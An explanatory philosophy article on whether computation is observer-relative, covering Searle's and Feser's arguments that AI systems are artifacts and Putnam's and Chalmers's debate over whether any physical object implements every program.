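# The observer-relativity of computation and whether all AI is artifact

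## What does the argument say?

The observer-relativity of computation is the thesis that a physical thing is a computer only because someone builds it, uses it or regards it as one. Its best-known defender, the American philosopher John Searle, used it against the idea that the brain is a digital computer. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, an address to the American Philosophical Association, Searle (1990) argued that nobody could discover that a brain, or anything else, is a digital computer by virtue of its physics alone. Ten years earlier, he had used a different argument against the separate idea that the mind is a program.

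Edward Feser, an American philosopher who follows Aristotle and his medieval interpreter Thomas Aquinas, classes computers as artifacts, along with watches, cars and hammocks. In this tradition, an artifact is a thing whose form and purpose are imposed from outside on materials that have natures of their own. Combining this classification with Searle's thesis gives a short argument that every AI system is an artifact, including those whose inner workings no engineer wrote.

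### Vines and hammocks

In Book II of the *Physics*, Aristotle distinguishes things that exist by nature from things that have other causes. Animals and their parts, plants, and the simple bodies (earth, fire, air and water) exist by nature. They all have an inner source of change and rest, whether the change is movement, growth or some other alteration. A bed or a coat has no such source as a bed or a coat, though a bed does have one as wood. Aristotle takes an example from an earlier Greek thinker, Antiphon. If someone planted a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, the shoot would be wood, not a bed. Antiphon concluded that the real nature of a thing is its material. Aristotle thinks the form has the better claim, since human beings produce human beings but beds never produce beds.

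Aristotle adds that when a doctor cures himself, the source of the change lies in the patient, but only because the same man happens to be both patient and doctor. In the same way, he thinks, some products of art can cause changes in themselves, but not in virtue of what they are. So a made thing, such as a machine, does not become natural just because it can alter itself.

Feser's stock example replaces the bed with a hammock that Tarzan ties from living liana vines. In *Substance, teleology, and intentionality*, Feser (2023) distinguishes the vine from the hammock in three ways. One is Aristotle's criterion of an internal source of change. The vine sinks roots, draws up water and climbs toward the canopy because of its own tendencies, whereas the hammock keeps its shape only as long as Tarzan keeps retying and pruning it.

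Natural substances and artifacts also differ in form. The vine has a substantial form, which makes it the kind of thing it is. The sign of a substantial form is that the whole has powers that do not reduce to the sum of its parts' powers, and Feser holds that the vine's powers do not reduce to those of its cells and molecules. The hammock has only an accidental form, an arrangement added to things that already exist. Its powers come from the vines and from Tarzan's intention to lie on them.

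The remaining mark is the end, or purpose. Growing and taking in water are intrinsic ends of the vine, because it tends toward them by its own nature. Holding up a sleeper is an extrinsic end that Tarzan gives it. The vine's ends follow from its form, but Tarzan chooses the hammock's knots to suit the end he has in mind, which is somewhere to nap. An end in this sense needs no mind to pursue it. Feser's example in *Aristotle's Revenge* (2019) is the phosphorus in a match head, which is directed toward flame and heat although it has no desires.

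Living vines make the example vivid because they grow out of shape, but most materials don't resist in this way. *Nature versus art* (Feser, 2011) therefore considers a hammock of dead vines. The dead wood no longer grows out of shape, but it still has no tendency to be a hammock. Its tendency is to be durable, which makes it useful for hammocks and many other things. A computer seems closer to this case than to the living one, and the same piece lists computers as artifacts. *Welcome to the machine* (Feser, 2014) treats the metal parts of a watch in the same way. They are true substances as metal, with a natural tendency to conduct electricity and to bend, but they have no natural tendency to tell the time.

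Some things are neither substances nor artifacts. Suppose Tarzan forgets his hammock, the vines die, and it falls to the ground in a tangle. The tangle has no nature of its own, and nobody has a purpose for it any more. Feser calls it an aggregate, like a heap of stones at the foot of a hill. It may even hold back rainwater as a dam would, but it is not a dam, because nobody put it there for that. In his 2011 discussion, Feser reaches the same conclusion about vines that blow by chance into the shape of a hammock.

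This is one reading of Aristotle among several. Stump (2003), in *Aquinas*, finds a similar view in Aquinas, on which no artifact is a substance because its parts remain what they were when joined, as an axe's metal blade and wooden handle do. According to Corkum (2023), in *Aristotle on Artifactual Substances*, most interpreters agree that Aristotle denied that artifacts are substances but disagree about why. Corkum thinks Aristotle counted them as substances, only less fundamental ones. If Corkum is right, something can be both an artifact and a substance, so an argument that AI is an artifact establishes less than Feser wants.

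### Money and chairs

Searle draws a different distinction, between features that exist regardless of what anyone thinks and features that can't exist without conscious agents. He made it in The New York Review of Books in 1999, in a review of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He calls the first kind intrinsic or observer-independent, and it includes mass, molecules and mountains. Money, marriage, government and football games are observer-relative. The chemistry of a dollar bill is intrinsic, but the paper is a dollar bill only because people treat it as one.

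In his 1990 address, Searle uses chairs as an example. Someone might find in nature an object with exactly the shape of a chair, and people could sit on it. But Searle argues that nobody could find in nature an object that serves as a chair independently of anyone who uses it or regards it that way. He thinks the same is true of computation. A scientist might find a pattern of events in a brain that matches the running of a text editor, but the pattern would be a computation only under somebody's interpretation.

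"Observer-relative" does not mean "arbitrary", as the philosopher of technology Peter Kroes explains in *Screwdriver Philosophy* (2003), his study of Searle's *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). Searle holds that an object is a screwdriver only because people made it, use it or regard it as one, but that anyone can find out, as a matter of fact, whether a given object is a screwdriver. Use alone is not enough, since Searle agrees that a coin is not a screwdriver even though it can turn a screw. Kroes complains that Searle has no adequate account of the difference. Someone who accepts Searle's view of computation can therefore still correctly say that one machine is running a language model and the machine next to it is not.

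Searle claims in his 1995 book that every teleological function is observer-relative, meaning that a thing is *for* something only in relation to someone's values. In his view, it is a fact of nature that the heart pumps blood, but pumping is what the heart is for only because we value survival. Feser disagrees, holding that the eye is for seeing whether or not anyone takes an interest in eyes. Searle's full position is incompatible with Aristotle's natural ends, so an argument that draws on both philosophers must take from Searle only his claim about computation.

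### The three premises

A program is a list of instructions precise enough for a machine to carry out without judgement. A neural network is a calculation that such a program performs. The input is a set of numbers that encode, for example, a sentence. In each layer of the network, the machine multiplies the incoming numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to each sum. The next layer repeats the process on those results, and the last layer produces numbers that people read as, for instance, the likely next word. A large language model has billions of weights, and training sets them automatically. They start as more or less random numbers. The machine runs the network on some examples, measures how far the output is from a target, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes and moves on to more examples.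 People choose the layout of the network, the examples and the measure of error, but not the individual weights.

The argument then goes as follows.

1. What makes a physical thing an AI system is the computation it performs.
2. A thing performs a computation only relative to someone who assigns that computation to it or intends it.
3. A thing that is what it is only relative to makers or users is an artifact.

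So every AI system is an artifact, however it was produced.

This argument is a reconstruction from Searle and Feser, not a quotation from either. Premise 2 is Searle's, and he supports it by arguing that being a symbol is not a physical property in the way that mass is. The nearest thing to premise 3 is a passing phrase in the 2014 essay, where Feser calls the teleological functions of cups and computers "observer-relative". When he argues directly that computers are artifacts, as in the 2023 essay, he appeals to form and ends and doesn't need Searle's thesis. He also warns there that the relation between Searle and the Aristotelians over computers is more complicated than a simple parallel. One complication appears in *Science, computers, and Aristotle* (2017), where Feser writes that notions such as algorithm and software apply to the natural world only if an Aristotelian philosophy of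 nature is correct. This conditional claim leaves open a kind of computation in nature that premise 2 rules out.

Premise 1 is the least controversial of the three. If one of two identical racks of chips runs a chatbot and the other runs a payroll, only the first is an AI system, and the difference must be something about what it computes. But the premise also assumes that the AI is a physical thing, which is open to dispute. Olson (2019), in *The Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether the intelligent thing would be the computer, some part of it, or the program, and finds that hardly anyone has tried to answer. For someone who thinks the AI is the program, an abstract pattern that many machines can run, the argument would need restating from the start.

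Premise 2 is worded to cover both users and designers. Users assign a computation when they read a machine's output as an answer, and designers intend one when they build the machine to produce it. Without either group, the voltages would still rise and fall as before, but on Searle's view the changes would no longer add up to a computation. Some philosophers reach a similar conclusion by a different argument, following Saul Kripke and James Ross, that the physical facts about a machine never settle which mathematical function it computes.

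Premise 3 relies on the Aristotelian division of things into substances, artifacts and aggregates. A thing that belongs to its kind only because of makers or users does not have that kind by nature, so under that description it is not a substance. It is not a mere aggregate either, because somebody has a purpose for it, so it must be an artifact. The words "what it is" limit the premise to cases where the thing would no longer belong to the kind in question without those people. If Tarzan swings on a vine, the vine becomes a rope relative to him, but it was a vine before he came along and will still be one after he lets go.

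The conclusion applies only to the AI system as an AI system, just as Antiphon's point concerned the bed as a bed. The silicon in the chips keeps whatever nature silicon has.

### Where training comes in

None of the three premises refers to how a thing came about, so the argument, if sound, covers trained networks as well as hand-written programs. This holds even if training seems more like growth than construction, because training leaves the machine with physical states that store numbers, and premise 2 applies to physical states whatever their history. By premise 2, a memory chip that happened to hold the weights of a working chatbot after a power surge would not be an AI system until someone treated it as one, much as vines that blow into the shape of a hammock are not a hammock.

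Searle had a further reason to think that neural networks did not affect his argument. In the 1999 review he appealed to the Church-Turing thesis, roughly the claim that a simple symbol-shuffling machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure. Such a machine can therefore compute anything that a neural net computes.

On the Aristotelian side, Feser calls whether human beings made a thing "a secondary issue". New dog breeds and water made in a laboratory are man-made but natural, because they have substantial forms, while a chance heap of stones is not man-made and still has no nature as a heap. So a network is not made natural by the fact that no one designed its individual weights, and the fact that a company built it does not by itself make it an artifact. An opponent may therefore ask whether training could produce something with powers and ends of its own, as breeding does. Premise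 2, if true, rules this out.

Some Aristotelians would give origin more weight. Marmodoro and a co-author argue that, for Aquinas, the artisan's part in making a thing is what keeps it from having the unity of a substance. On that reading, how a network came to be would matter a good deal. Cooper (2025), in *Examining Aristotle's Substance*, suggests that advances in the autonomy of AI could warrant redrawing the line between artifacts and natural substances.

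The argument bears on whether an AI could have a nature, and with it a good, of its own. In the natural law tradition that Feser defends, what is good for a thing is what helps it reach the ends it has by virtue of its substantial form. Water is good for a vine and drought is bad for it, whatever anyone wants from the vine. A sagging hammock is bad for Tarzan rather than for the hammock. If AI systems are artifacts, then a chatbot that gives wrong answers fails its makers or users, and retraining or deleting it thwarts no end of its own.

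Even if a trained network turned out to be natural rather than an artifact, it could still have little or no welfare. In Feser's account, phosphorus has natural ends but nothing like the good that an eye or a kidney serves in an animal. Consciousness is a separate question. Searle saw no objection in principle to building hardware that causes consciousness, as long as it duplicates the relevant causal powers of the brain, just as an artificial heart really pumps blood. Such a machine's experiences would come from those powers and not from any program it ran, so showing that it was an artifact *as an AI system* would not settle whether it was conscious.

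## Why did Searle hold that computation depends on an observer?

Premise 2 began as a claim about brains. By 1990 many philosophers and psychologists held that the brain is a digital computer, a view that Searle calls cognitivism. They thought experiments would settle the matter, as they had settled whether the heart is a pump. Searle asked what kind of fact about a brain could make it a computer. He found that specialists disagreed about what a digital computer or a symbol is, so he went back to the definition that the British mathematician Alan Turing gave in the 1930s.

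A Turing machine works on a tape of squares. It can change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0, or move the tape one square left or right. Its program is a list of instructions, each with a condition and the action to take when it holds. A home computer has voltages instead of a tape of 0s and 1s, and engineers have agreed to count some voltages as 0 and others as 1. Searle therefore concluded that anyone who wants to know whether an object is a digital computer has to look for something in it that people could treat as 0s and 1s.

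### Carburettors and pigeons

Many different physical systems could serve as a computer. Searle cites the philosopher Ned Block, who describes electrical gates in which 4 volts counts as 1 and 7 volts as 0, and then an equivalent system of cats, mice and cheese, in which a cat strains at its leash and pulls open a gate. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined a group of pigeons that peck as a Turing machine. Defenders of cognitivism enjoyed these examples and saw no problem in them. They thought computers could be made of different materials, just as a carburettor, which mixes fuel with air in older petrol engines, can be made of brass or steel.

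Searle thinks the comparison between computers and carburettors fails. A carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect, so only some materials will serve. A computer has to have states to which someone can assign 0s and 1s, with the right transitions between them, and its physics is otherwise irrelevant. On Searle's view, a silicon chip and a flock of pigeons that run the same program have in common only that people can read the same symbols into both.

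Searle next argues that "symbol", unlike "mass", does not name a physical feature. Every symbol is some physical thing, such as an ink mark or a voltage. But no physical property makes a thing a symbol, or makes two things the same symbol, since a 1 can be a voltage in one machine and the position of a cog in another. If computing is the manipulation of symbols, then in Searle's words "computational states are not discovered within the physics, they are assigned to the physics".

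One possible objection is that a computer is just a system whose distinct physical states follow one another in a regular way, and that the 0s and 1s are a convenient shorthand. Searle replies that a physical state still counts as computational only when someone has given it a computational role or interpretation. Here he mostly restates his claim and offers little argument for it, and his critics have focused on that gap.

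### The Chinese Room and the wall

Searle was already famous for the Chinese Room, his 1980 thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and an English rule book for matching them by shape. People outside hand in questions, and by following the rules he hands back answers as good as a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Searle assumed that a computer manipulates symbols, and denied only that the symbols mean anything to it. In 1990 he withdrew that assumption and remarked that he should have seen the point ten years earlier.

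So the two arguments are independent. Someone could think that the man in the room does understand Chinese, in some roundabout way, and still agree that computation needs an observer. The new argument also leads to a stranger verdict on cognitivism. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle considers two readings of the question of whether the brain is a digital computer. If it means only whether people could interpret the brain as computing, the answer is an uninteresting yes, since they could interpret anything that way. If it means whether brain processes are computations in their own right, Searle's answer is an equally uninteresting no.

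Searle's best-known example is the wall behind his back, which he claimed was running Wordstar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern among its moving molecules matched the structure of the program. This is universal realizability, the claim that any sufficiently complex object implements any program under some description. Searle said in 1990 that a tighter definition of computation could probably block it, and by 1992 he no longer thought it a serious problem, although many readers have taken it to be the heart of his case. He suggested that a better definition would require causal relations among the states, strong enough to determine what the system would have done under different conditions. A laptop presumably passes that test and the wall fails it. But Searle held that even the laptop's states are symbols only because people treat them as symbols, so showing that walls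 do not run Wordstar does not refute premise 2.

### Who reads the symbols?

If computation needs someone to interpret it, a brain could compute only if it had an interpreter. Searle accuses cognitive scientists of assuming one without saying so, a mistake known as the homunculus fallacy, after the Latin for "little man". His main example is David Marr, who described vision as a process that starts from a two-dimensional array on the retina and ends with a three-dimensional description of the world. Searle asks who would read the description. A little man in the head would need eyes and a brain of his own, so his vision would need explaining too.

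The philosopher Daniel Dennett had an answer to this, which Searle illustrates with multiplication. A computer can multiply six by eight by adding six to itself seven times, so the little man who multiplies can be replaced by a less intelligent one who can only add. The adding breaks down into simple operations on binary digits, until the only little men left can do nothing but tell a 0 from a 1. A simple switch can do that, so no little man is needed.

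Searle replies that even the switch has only two physical states, and somebody outside has to count one of them as 0 and the other as 1. He adds that cognitivists already admit that the multiplication depends on an observer but deny this at the bottom level, where he thinks it is just as true. We could also describe a nail as computing how far to go into the board from the force of the hammer and the density of the wood. The description might even be useful, but supposing that the nail follows an algorithm would not help anyone understand hammering better.

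The American philosopher Ronald Endicott, a critic of Searle, denies that cognitivists admit any such thing. In *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, Endicott (1996) points out that on the usual view the higher levels are as real as the bottom one and depend on it, much as the properties of a whole depend on its parts. He quotes John Haugeland, one of the writers Searle cites, to the effect that the interesting level of a machine may have nothing to do with bits. This correction seems fair, and it removes the argument based on the supposed admission, but it doesn't answer Searle's question about the switch.

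Searle sees no puzzle with an ordinary computer, because "each user is the homunculus in question". The same goes for a chatbot, since people read its output. He can therefore accept that it computes and deny only that it would do so without them.

### What a program can cause

Searle also argues that a program has no causal powers beyond those of the hardware that runs it. If the 0s and 1s exist only relative to an observer, they cannot cause anything, and the voltages produce all the effects. He admits that this sounds wrong to anyone who uses computers. People say that a key had a certain effect because the machine was running the text editor vi rather than emacs, and this looks like an ordinary causal explanation.

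He answers that such explanations combine the physics of the machine with the intentions of the people who programmed it. He compares them to explaining why a book opens with a remark about happy families by saying that it is *Anna Karenina* and not *The Brothers Karamazov*. That explanation is good, but it depends on what Tolstoy wrote.

In his 1992 book, Searle considers the harder case of computers that fly aeroplanes, where we explain how they do it by describing the program. He answers that a whole class of physical systems have patterns that would let us encode the relevant information in them, and that any of these systems could fly the plane with the right sensors and controls. They share a pattern because manufacturers designed them to, but we still decide what counts as information about altitude.

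Endicott notes that this is not independent support for premise 2, because Searle's stated reason for denying causal powers to the 0s and 1s is that they are observer-relative. Someone who rejects premise 2 can say that the shared pattern is the program, and that this pattern makes all these systems fly the plane in the same way.

Searle wrote in 1992 that nothing is intrinsically computational except conscious agents who intentionally go through computations. Turing had compared a machine to a person doing long division step by step, and said that both carry out the same algorithm. Searle agrees about the person, because she follows the rules consciously and they help explain what she writes down. But he thinks the machine is only built to behave as if it followed them. Premise 2 can accommodate the exception for conscious agents, since the person who does the calculation also intends it.

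Searle later drew a practical conclusion. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes his review of *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about the dangers of very capable AI. Searle wrote that superintelligent computers rising up to kill us are "not a real danger" because, literally speaking, they would have no intelligence, motivation or agency. This does not follow from his account of the aeroplane. On that account, the hardware has all its physical effects whether or not anyone interprets it, so an autopilot that flies into a mountain does the same damage even if its computations are observer-relative.

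### Chairs, bathtubs and picnics

The 1992 book has a fuller version of the chair comparison. Searle argues that a world that never had any observers or users would still contain mountains, molecules and gravitational attraction, but no chairs, bathtubs or nice days for a picnic, because these expressions pick things out by a feature that people have assigned to them. Some shapes are still much better to sit on than others, and some physical systems are likewise much better suited to computation, which is why people build computers out of silicon and not out of cats and cheese.

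This is the closest Searle's writing on computation comes to the conclusion that a computer is an artifact. Feser makes a similar point about dead vines, which are useful for hammocks because they are durable, although they have no tendency to be hammocks. Similarly, silicon would be useful for computing without having any tendency to compute.

But Searle's list includes both artifacts and things that are not artifacts. Carpenters make chairs, but nobody makes a nice day for a picnic, and no Aristotelian would call a sunny afternoon an artifact. Only its suitability for picnics depends on us. Searle gives no reason to class computers with chairs rather than with the afternoon. He did not need one, because he wanted to show that science could not discover computation in the brain, and for that it is enough that computation depends on us in some way. An argument that AI is artifact also requires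 the claim that being a computer is more like being a chair than like being a nice day for a picnic.

### Hearts and genes

Endicott reviews Searle's reasons for holding that syntax is observer-relative and concludes that they need not trouble someone who believes computation is real, because their key premises need further support. One of his complaints is that Searle uses "intrinsic" in three ways. When Searle says that syntax is not intrinsic to physics, he sometimes means that the physical facts do not determine it, and sometimes that no one can define "symbol" in physical terms. Most often he means that syntax is not real and that we only speak as if it were there. These are different claims, and a feature might be real even though physicists have no word for it.

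In *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, a paper sympathetic to Searle on other points, Preston argues that a property can be absent from physics without depending on people. Physics does not mention hearts, but a heart pumps blood whether or not anyone treats it as a pump. Searle uses the pumping heart as an example of an intrinsic fact, so he cannot mean that only the vocabulary of physics describes what is really there.

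His best reply is to imagine a world without observers. Hearts would still pump in that world, because pumping is something a heart does to blood. (Searle does count what the heart is *for* as observer-relative.) The voltages in an abandoned computer would still change too, but in his view none of them would be a 1. This thought experiment gives "intrinsic" a single sense and explains why hearts pass the test. It does not persuade anyone who thinks the abandoned computer would still be computing, which is the question at issue.

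Genes are a harder case for Searle because they seem to involve a code. Each group of three chemical units in DNA, or triplet, stands for one amino acid, a building block of proteins. In *Observer Relativity, Physical Properties and Computation*, White takes this process to be syntactic and reports that Endicott does too. White stresses that nothing in the nature of a triplet ties it to its amino acid, so the code might have been different, just as engineers might have swapped the voltages for 0 and 1. But nobody chose the genetic code. Once it had arisen by some accident, there were good reasons for it to persist, because a standard code makes it easier for organisms to produce viable variants. If White is right, an arbitrary correspondence between physical states and what they stand for can exist without anyone setting it up.

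Searle could answer that the triplets do not stand for anything. He lists the DNA theory of inheritance among the genuine causal explanations in biology, and he also shows how to replace an explanation that appeals to purpose. Before Darwin, people said that a plant turned its leaves to the sun because it wanted to survive. Now we say that a hormone, auxin, moves the leaves, and that plants whose leaves move this way are more likely to survive. Similarly, he could say that a triplet causes the cell to add a certain amino acid, and that calling this a code is our interpretation of the chemistry.

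If a causal explanation makes genes real, a defender of computation can give the same kind of explanation for a chip. A pattern of voltages causes the chip to add two numbers or, more carefully, to enter the state that we read as their sum. The defender may say that "computation" never meant more than this. Searle would then have to insist on the definition in terms of assigned symbols. He does limit his conclusion to "the standard definitions of computation", and the mechanistic account of computation starts from a different definition, which needs no interpreter.

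Endicott also denies that the assignment of symbols is a free choice, because some ways of treating a thing are correct and others are not. He reports a referee's suggestion that many objects might have the *capacity* to implement a program, in the sense that their states can match its structure, but that only those with the right causal interaction between the stored program and the device actually implement it. He also thinks that if an interpretation of a system's symbols keeps making sense of its behaviour as it copes with its surroundings, we have good grounds for thinking the interpretation is right. A chatbot does well by this standard, since interpreting its outputs as English sentences keeps working for questions nobody has asked it before. Searle would reply that all this shows why one interpretation is more useful than the others, and that manufacturers went to great lengths to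 make it so. This reply is reasonable for a computer but less convincing for a brain, which had no manufacturer.

### Assignment without observers

Preston thinks Searle was right about something but put it badly. Very few things are true of an object merely because someone is observing it. A chair that nobody ever sits on is still a chair, though in unusual cases, such as a beach stone used as a paperweight, an object may be what it is only while somebody uses it that way. For a computer, according to Preston, people must at some point have set up a correspondence between its electrical states and the basic digits. It makes no difference which correspondence they chose, but someone had to choose one. After that, whether the object is a computer and what it is computing are objective matters that don't depend on anyone's present opinion.

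He thinks nothing in physics, chemistry or biology works like this, since no scientist supposes that an object's properties depend on an earlier labelling of its parts. White's example of the genetic code somewhat weakens this claim, though that code evolved and nobody assigned it. Preston adds that if we come to speak of natural systems as computing, we will have extended the concept of computation rather than made a discovery.

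Preston's version suits the artifact argument better than Searle's. It makes computation depend on a past act of design, as being a hammock does, and so avoids the odd suggestion that a data centre might stop computing when everyone looks away. But it also weakens the argument in one respect, because Preston shows only that the computers we have built depend on an assignment. Whether everything that deserves to be called a computer must do so is partly a matter of how broadly we use the word.

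### Neural networks and analog chips

Searle aimed these arguments at digital computers and at what Endicott calls "classical" cognitivism, the view that thinking is the manipulation of symbols by rule. Neural networks were a rival to that view in 1990, but Searle (1990), in the Scientific American article *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, argued that they made no difference because a step-by-step machine can compute whatever a network can. He gave the same reason again in 1999. He imagined a "Chinese gym" full of people who know no Chinese and who do the work of the network's nodes and connections. The gym gives the right answers, but nobody in it understands them. This extension of the Chinese Room bears on whether a network understands and leaves open whether its computing depends on an observer. According to Endicott, Searle's position on such networks seems to have changed between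 this article and his 1992 book.

The observer argument applies unchanged to networks that run on digital chips. The chip holds the weights as patterns of voltage that engineers have agreed to read as binary digits. When a layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, it does what Searle's machine does with six times eight, only many more times. Training changes the voltages but not the convention for reading them. So on Preston's version, too, a trained network depends on an assignment that people made before its training began.

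Searle also discusses a reflex that changes with learning. When a person's head moves, the reflex turns the eyes by an equal amount in the opposite direction, which keeps the image still, and it adjusts if the person puts on magnifying spectacles. Searle says the brain does not compute the movement by an unconscious rule or revise such a rule with experience. On his account, fluid moves in the inner ear, neurons fire along two pathways, one of which can change with experience, and the eye muscles contract. He would presumably say the same of a network whose weights change during training, and deny that learning makes a mechanism follow rules of its own.

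The argument from Turing's definition does not apply as it stands to analog hardware, which need not use 0s and 1s. Some chips store each weight as the conductance of a small component, meaning how easily current flows through it. The chip applies a voltage that represents the input, and the resulting current equals the voltage multiplied by the conductance. Searle's reply to people who define computation without 0s and 1s was about systems with distinct states, but he worded it to cover any physical state. An engineer also still has to decide which conductance counts as a weight of 0.3.

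Even so, the multiplication looks less like a convention here than it does in a digital chip, because the current really is the product of the other two quantities. Someone who read all three off logarithmic scales, as on a slide rule, would say that the component adds, which supports Searle. He could also point out that the heating element in a kettle obeys the same law, so if that were enough for computing, the kettle would be doing arithmetic whenever it was heating water.

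## Does every physical object run every program?

When Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running Wordstar, he meant that some pattern in its molecules is isomorphic to the program. This means someone could pair each state of the program with a state of the wall so that whenever the program passes from one state to the next, the wall passes between the corresponding states. He gave no proof that a big enough wall runs every program, but the philosopher Hilary Putnam had published a proof of a similar claim two years earlier, in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988).

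If Putnam is right, premise 2 follows almost directly. A rack of chips running a chatbot and a rack running payroll software would each be running both programs, and so would the floor beneath them. No physical fact would make only one of them an AI system, so the difference would have to come from people.

According to *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), Putnam did more than any other philosopher in the 1960s and 1970s to establish computational functionalism, the view that mental states are computational states that could exist in many different materials. He publicly broke with this view in his 1988 book. If a rock implements every computation, computation can't be what distinguishes minds from rocks.

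### A rock between 12:00 and 12:07

Putnam's theorem is that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton" (quoted in Giunti 2017, *What is a physical realization*). An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, such as a rock. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state comes next. The proof begins with automata that take no input, so the next state depends only on the present one.

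Putnam assumes that a rock is never in the same total physical state twice. Light and gravity reach it from sources that act as natural clocks, so the rock at 12:05 differs at least minutely from the rock at 12:02. He then takes an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. If it starts in A, its first seven states are ABABABA. Putnam argues in three steps that the rock goes through the same sequence.

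1. Divide the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven minutes. Let s1 be the collection of all the total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the collection for the second minute, and so on to s7. Since the rock never repeats a state, the collections don't overlap.
2. Define A as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7", and B as "s2 or s4 or s6".
3. Compare the rock with the automaton, minute by minute.

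| Minute starting at | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the rock | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
| State of the automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

The rock always goes from A to B and from B to A. The choice of automaton makes no difference. For one that cycles through three states, ABCABCA, we would define A as "s1 or s4 or s7", B as "s2 or s5" and C as "s3 or s6", and the rock would have run that automaton in the same seven minutes.

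Putnam also has to show that being in A *causes* the rock to go into B. He imagines a being with unlimited mathematical ability who knows that the rock is in A at a certain time and what acts on it from then on. This being could work out the rock's exact state and everything it will do next, including going into B.

The best-known reply is David Chalmers's *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). Chalmers first sets aside the complaint that "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" is not a natural state, because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would support it. He also thinks it is a misreading to say that Putnam's states change with time. The clock times only help us pick out the states, as we might pick out a person as "whoever was in the room at noon".

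### What the rock would have done

Chalmers objects that the rock does not follow the automaton's rule, although on one occasion it went through states that fit the rule. To follow the rule "A leads to B", the rock would have to go from A to B however it got into A. He compares this to gravity, which would not be a law if it held only between 12:00 and 12:07 today because of unusual conditions.

The rock fails this test partly because its surroundings might have been different. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state outside all seven collections, which Putnam's definitions don't cover. His all-knowing being can predict B only because it knows in advance what will act on the rock during the next minute, and Chalmers thinks it has no right to use that knowledge.

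The rock also fails on states that never came up. Suppose the automaton has two more states, C and D, and its rule adds that C leads to D and D leads to C. A run that starts in A never reaches them. But anything that really runs this automaton would go into D if it were in C. Putnam has matched only the trace of one run, so he has not even specified what C would be in the rock.

Chalmers then repairs the proof on Putnam's behalf by supposing that the rock contains a clock and a dial. The clock is any part that reliably goes through a series of different states whatever the surroundings do. Chalmers suggests that patterns of radioactive decay might serve. The dial is a part with many possible settings that keeps whichever setting it has, such as a mark on the surface. We write the rock's state as a pair of numbers, with the clock first and the dial second. With the dial at 1, we count (1,1)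 as A, (2,1) as B, (3,1) as A, and so on. With the dial at 2, we count (1,2) as C, (2,2) as D and (3,2) as C. This mapping also gives the right results for counterfactual cases. If the dial had been at 2, the rock would have gone from C to D and back to C, even if a cloud had passed overhead. The same method works for any automaton without input, provided the clock never runs out of new states.

Requiring reliable counterfactuals therefore does not by itself rule out the trivial mappings. Chalmers concludes that automata without input are the wrong thing to look at, since they can only follow one sequence of states until they start to repeat. He says the same of a wind-up toy or a videotape of someone's life.

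Putnam agreed that his theorem does not extend to automata with input, which can branch, because a rock does not have the right inputs and outputs. He claimed instead that anything with the right outputs for its inputs runs *every* automaton with that outward behaviour. Chalmers shows that this is true of a system that has a dial and a memory of its past inputs. A clock and a dial are not enough, since the clock goes through the same states whatever the input is. His example is a machine that outputs zero for every number it receives, and another that checks whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. If the first machine also keeps a mark for each input, we can group the possible series of marks so that they match the steps of the prime test. By the definition so far, the first machine is then testing for primes. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but admits that, as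 things stand, he has to accept it.

### Matching part by part

Chalmers's solution is to give the states parts. In his combinatorial state automaton, each state is a list of components, and a rule determines how the next value of each component depends on the present values of the others and on the input. A neural network fits this description well, with the numbers in its layers as the components. To run such an automaton, a physical thing must have a separate region for each component, and the regions must interact as the rule requires for every combination of values, including combinations that never occur.

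The marks on the lazy machine no longer help. Each region could keep a record of the inputs, but a region that holds only its own record cannot respond to what the other regions are doing. So if we combined one region's state with different states of the others, the result would usually be wrong.

One kind of trivial mapping remains. Each region of an object could record the complete previous state of every region, along with the input. With three regions, each record would become about three times longer at every step, so after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10^47 times its original length. Chalmers points out that such an object would soon outgrow the known universe. He is still uneasy that it would count as running the automaton, and suggests also requiring one uniform mechanism behind each transition, but leaves the details open.

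The definition may also be too strict. Some computers keep moving a value from one part of memory to another, so the value has no region of its own. This happens in AI hardware, where a chip may reuse the same memory for successive layers. Chalmers suggests that such a machine runs a more detailed automaton, which is related to the intended one in a purely mathematical way.

Chalmers thinks Searle's wall almost certainly does not run Wordstar. To run it, the wall would need regions that would have responded correctly if someone had pressed a different key, and nothing suggests that the molecules in a wall are organised this way.

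Not everyone accepts that it matters what a system would have done in other circumstances. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, a rejoinder to Chalmers, Bishop (2002) argues for a weaker result, that over a limited time every open system implements the trace of an automaton as it executes a program. *From Maps to Metabolism* builds on this kind of result to argue that if computational structure alone determined whether a thing was conscious, rocks, clouds, rivers and the economy would be conscious. Chalmers mentions a related puzzle from the philosopher Tim Maudlin. Blocking a connection that is idle at the moment changes what the system would have done, but it is hard to believe that it changes what the system is experiencing now.

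This is a serious problem for theories that consciousness consists in computing. It is less of a problem for premise 2, which is about what makes something run a program. A recording of a conversation with a chatbot contains a perfect trace of one run, but nobody would call it a chatbot, because it can't answer new questions.

### Work done by the mapping

Another weakness of Putnam's proof is that we had to run the automaton ourselves and write down ABABABA before we could define A and B. To show that the rock was running a chatbot, we would need a complete, step-by-step list of the chatbot's internal states, and only a machine already running the chatbot could realistically give us one. The rock would contribute only a series of distinct states to match with the list.

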